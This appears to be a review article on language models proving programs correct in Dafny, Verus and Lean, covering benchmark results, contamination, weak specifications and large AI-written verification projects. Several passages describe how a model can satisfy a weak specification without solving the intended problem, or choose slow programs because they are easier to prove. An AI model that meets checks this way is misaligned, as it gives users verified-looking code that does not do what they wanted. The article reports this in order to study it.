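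| Model | Source | Attempts allowed | First attempt | Final score | Failures later fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Loughridge and colleagues | 10 | 53.8% | 67.8% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, trained on Dafny | Bakšys and colleagues | 10 | 55.8% | 56.9% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | Breen and colleagues | 20 | 54.6% | 88.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Breen and colleagues | 20 | 68.5% | 92.7% | 77% |

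On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 did barely better than the best model of early 2024, and slightly worse than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Dafny. First attempts seem to depend heavily on familiarity with Dafny, and Dafny code is rare. Breen and colleagues count about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. But the small model gained almost nothing from nine more attempts, whereas GPT-5.5 fixed three quarters of its failures on later attempts. Extra reasoning also helped mainly on later attempts, since raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from low to medium increased its first-attempt rate by only half a point but its final score by 3.6 points.

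The extra attempts can't explain much of the rise. Most of AxDafny's gains came in the first five rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 85.3% by then, whereas the 2024 models had levelled off near 65% after five. AxDafny's memory and reviewer may have helped, but Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89.2% without them. More likely, the newer models make better use of Dafny's feedback.

As in 2024, however, there was no control run without error messages, so some of the gain could come simply from having more attempts. The best evidence that the messages help is a smaller experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. They trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model on correct proofs only, and another on correct proofs plus plain-language explanations of Dafny's errors. The second version did slightly worse on the first attempt but better after five.

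### Did the models remember the answers?

The GitHub programs in DafnyBench were public by the end of 2023, with their hints in place. Any later model may have been trained on them, and could then reproduce memorized hints. The results above give only indirect evidence of whether this happened. A direct test would compare a model's score on these programs with its score on equally hard ones written after its training ended.

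A model that had memorised a file should succeed on the first attempt, but GPT-5.5 failed on its first attempt at 45% of all the programs and about 62% of those that need hints. Its first-attempt success rate was less than a percentage point above that of Claude 3 Opus, although the programs had been public for much longer by then. A model can also reach a rate in the mid-fifties without recalling the files, as the small model in ATLAS did after training on other Dafny programs. That model's original training data may have included some of the GitHub files, but before the Dafny training it solved only 31.8% on the first attempt, barely more than Dafny verifies without hints.

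Recall could still contribute, since a model might half remember an invariant and use the error messages to get the details right, which would look like repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher first-attempt score, 68.5%, could mean that it knows Dafny better or that it remembers more of the files. Bursuc and colleagues don't give a first-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.1, so we can't tell how much of its 89.2% came after the first attempt. Memory probably raises the scores somewhat, but it is a poor explanation for a rise that came mostly after the first attempt.

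The risk is greater for models trained on part of DafnyBench and tested on the rest. Bursuc and colleagues converted the benchmark into 443 tasks for their own collection and classed 42% of them as near-duplicates. Some of the duplication may come from splitting large files into several tasks, but it is consistent with the earlier suspicion that DafnyBench contains many answers to the same exercises. DafnyPro's two small models, which scored 68% and 70% on 197 held-out programs, may well have trained on programs very similar to those in the test.

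### The programs still unsolved

AxDafny's best run left 57 programs unsolved, and the seven models from 2025 together left about 25. Breen and colleagues don't analyse these failures, but some clues suggest that not all of them are due to difficult proofs.

GPT-5.5's score rose from 88.9% to 92.0% when it was allowed to add its own lemmas. The standard task permits only invariants and assertions, so the model failed about 24 programs under those rules that it was able to prove. The 70 programs that don't compile probably also cause failures, at least for a model that follows its instructions. Length may cause others, since the longest program is some 7,000 to 10,000 tokens and might not have fit within the 2025 token limit even with no reasoning.

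Scores near 93% leave little room to measure further progress. One point is about eight programs and the standard error is 0.9 points, so a model that scored 94% might only be better at cleaning up broken files. No DafnyBench scores appear to have been published for the models released in autumn 2026. Recent work has turned to larger programs, where a proof can't be finished by filling gaps in a single short file. For example, Wesselink and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, treat DafnyPro as a solution to one part of the job and combine language models with human supervision for the rest.

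## 2025 and 2026: from supplying proof hints to writing and verifying whole programs

While scores on DafnyBench were rising, researchers began testing a harder task, in which a model receives only a specification and must write both the program and its proof. Bursuc and colleagues, who repeated the DafnyBench experiment in September 2025, call this vericoding. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a model writes unverified code from an informal description. Most of their paper is about a new vericoding benchmark with 12,504 specifications.

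### The vericoding benchmark

Of the specifications, 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Verus adds Dafny-style verification to Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. Like Dafny, it relies on an SMT solver. In Lean, the author builds the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The researchers took specifications from existing collections, including DafnyBench, and derived others from Python exercises and software documentation. They then had language models translate many of the specifications between the three languages.

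Each task is a file with gaps where the code, the proof and any lemmas should go. A script inserts the model's text into the gaps, so the model can't edit the specification. The script also searches for commands that switch off checking. If the verifier rejects the result, the model gets the errors and can try again, up to five attempts in total. The researchers tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks.

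| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The table leaves out another 4,006 Lean tasks, which have weaker specifications. GPT-5 solved 38% of those.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between languages. Dafny's integers have no size limit, whereas proofs in Verus must also account for Rust's machine integers, which overflow when they get too large. Verus is also newer, so models have trained on less of it. For Lean, they suspect that models have trained mainly on mathematical theorems rather than programs. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to prove after every step, while the models got that information only five times per task.

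Poor translation can't fully explain the gap, because success rates are higher in Dafny even on specifications that people originally wrote for Verus. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 91% of those 172 tasks in Dafny and 63% in Verus.

The gap between Verus and Lean is less certain. About a quarter of the Lean tasks use a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and all nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. When this group of tasks is excluded from both languages, GPT-5 scores about 25% in Verus and 22% in Lean. On the specifications from DafnyBench, the best model does better in Lean (32%) than in Verus (20%).

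The models could usually write a program but mostly failed to prove it correct. Adding an English description of the problem made no significant difference on the one group of tasks where the researchers tried it. Proving, the skill that DafnyBench isolates, was therefore still the main obstacle even when the models had to do everything else as well.

### DafnyBench without the code

Bursuc and colleagues built 443 of their Dafny tasks from DafnyBench. They deleted the code and helper lemmas along with the hints, split larger files into tasks with one method each, and dropped files without methods. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67% of these tasks, compared with 89.2% of the original benchmark.

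The 22-point difference can't be attributed to writing the code alone, because the two tests differ in other ways. The model had ten attempts on the original test and five here. Dafny could prove some of the original programs unaided, whereas here every program starts out empty. Splitting and filtering the files also changed the mix of programs.

Vericoding is easier than supplying hints in one respect, because the model writes the program itself instead of having to prove somebody else's code correct, however awkward that is. It can choose whichever program is simplest to prove, and switch to another if it gets stuck on the proof.

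### Correct but too slow

Breen and colleagues tested their AxDafny system on 250 programming contest problems that they had translated into Dafny. The model sees both the original problem statement and the formal specification. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them, compared with about 55% of DafnyBench. AxDafny, with its reviewer, its notes and up to 20 attempts, solved 56.4%.

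| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13% | 75% |
| Medium | 100 | 14% | 52% |
| Hard | 50 | 4% | 28% |

The single attempts did no better on easy problems than on medium ones, which suggests that they often failed because of Dafny rather than the contest problem. Problem difficulty mattered much more once a model could correct its mistakes. Extra attempts also kept helping for longer than on DafnyBench.

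Breen and colleagues then converted the verified programs to Python and ran them on the contest's own tests. Of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and four ran out of memory. Of the 52 solutions to medium problems, six passed. None of the failing programs gave a wrong answer, but those that ran out of time might have done so if they had finished.

The specifications did not limit time or memory, so a model could write a slow program with an easy proof. For example, a program that checks every element from left to right meets the same specification as the binary search, and its main invariant, that x is not among the elements checked so far, is easier to prove. But for an array of a million elements, it may need a million steps, while the binary search needs about 20.

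Part of the slowness comes from Dafny's own sets and maps, which run slowly after conversion to Python. Breen and colleagues don't measure how much each cause contributes. One could find out by converting efficient, hand-written Dafny solutions to Python and running them on the same tests.

### Specifications that ask for the wrong thing

A weak specification does little harm in DafnyBench because the model also receives the intended program. In vericoding, the model has only the specification to work from, so it could satisfy the binary search specification with a program that just returns −2.

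To see how often this happens, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and task source. In roughly 9% of these successes the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. About a quarter of the inspected programs therefore solved a different problem from the intended one. Weak specifications were especially common in Verus, where translation had often lost a requirement. Such flaws are probably less common across all the tasks, because a weak specification is easier to meet. But vericoding users see only the successes, so the rate among successes is the one that matters in practice.

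The contest problems had fewer defects. Breen and colleagues asked a language model to compare each specification with the problem statement. It flagged 14 of 250 (5.6%), which they corrected before the test. This check can miss errors, but the contest's tests found no wrong answers, which is some evidence that the specifications described the right results.

Two Lean benchmarks from 2025, CLEVER (161 problems) and VERINA (189 problems), test whether a model can write the specification itself. The model reads a description in English and must write a specification, then a program, then a proof that the program meets the specification. CLEVER also requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference one. Like the similar check in Clover, this requirement catches a missing postcondition only if the reference specification includes that postcondition.

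In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (May 2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on CLEVER. It wrote what they call "arguably valid" specifications for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). The qualifier is needed because an English sentence can have more than one reasonable formal version. CLEVER's problems are versions of small Python exercises that have been public since 2021, and describing one of these formally is much easier than describing a web browser, for example.

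The vericoding paper gives VERINA results only for the later steps, because Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote verified Lean programs for 15% of the problems, and the nine models together solved 25%. These figures are from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a hallucinated proof does no harm because the proof checker rejects it, but no comparable tool rejects a specification that leaves out what people wanted.

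In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize some of the company's own software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show the software to be correct, because the AI also wrote the model and the specification.

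### Proofs that existing libraries do not crash

One way to avoid the problem is to prove a property that is nearly the same for every program. For example, a library that reads images or compressed files should not crash, whatever else it does. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove this property for 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), they did this because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough.

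They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Each test contains a small program that passes its input to part of the library. This program already implies the specification that no input should make it crash. They aimed to prove this instead of testing it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. The researchers worked with the tests compiled for RISC-V, a processor family with a fairly simple instruction set. For each of 239 tests, Claude wrote a proof that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody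 has to trust the compiler or rewrite the library in a language like Dafny. The project took a few weeks.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is 33 lines per instruction. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines. No team of people would have written 180 million lines of proof, but long proofs are not necessarily deep, and much of a proof about machine code is bookkeeping about registers and memory.

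According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verification exposed bugs in the Monad blockchain that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

The fixes need separate checking, because a no-crash proof would also succeed for a patch that made a library reject every file. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the tests that needed no code changes, along with specifications for the tests Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

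The guarantee also assumes that the program is single-threaded and contains all its libraries, that the amount of memory is fixed, and that the processor and Linux behave as the proof's model of them describes. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't automatically apply to the version they run. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete program for x86, the most common type of processor in PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is much harder to model and believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

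Anthropic and Theorem tried to prove stronger properties in two cases. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it behaves as Python should. That proof relies on a formal description of Python's behavior, which could be wrong, so testing is still useful. The interpreter agreed with the standard version of Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases.

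### Signal, and code that AI wrote itself

An encrypted messenger has to keep messages secret as well as avoid crashing. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) presented proofs by Google DeepMind's AI agents about libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. They also proved that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. Earlier work had proved properties of Signal's protocol on paper, and the new proofs connect those properties to the unmodified machine code of a widely used implementation.

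People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents worked on the proofs without help. Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of the ARM processor. There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, so the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 now works for at least one important piece of security software. Still, 26,000 lines is a lot to read carefully, about half the length of all 782 DafnyBench programs combined.

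This guarantee is also limited. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging built around libsignal, not the whole library. They also exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

Both projects verified existing software. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library released at the end of November, is closer to vericoding because language models wrote all the code as well as the proofs. The developers start from a formal specification of each algorithm and a model of each type of processor. The language models then write the algorithm in assembly language, which is machine code in readable form, and prove in Lean that it computes the right result. They also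 prove that its running time does not depend on secret data, which rules out a side channel that ordinary correctness proofs do not cover.

The library covers every algorithm in a popular Python cryptography package, on six types of processor. A year earlier, the best model had solved 26% of the vericoding benchmark's Dafny tasks on large-number arithmetic of the kind cryptography uses. The library's developers also deal with the speed problem from the contest tasks by measuring every algorithm's speed and setting no limit on how aggressively the models optimize the code, since the proof will fail if an optimization breaks something.

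A verified program can still have bugs in the parts its proofs don't cover. In early 2026, a programmer used Claude to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *log who watches the watchers* reports 105 million test runs over a weekend, with no memory errors in the program's own code. Claude did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, according to an explanation quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

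The theorem about lean-zip also has a gap, since it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. Two programs that only copy a file would satisfy it, because "decompressing" the copy gives back the original.
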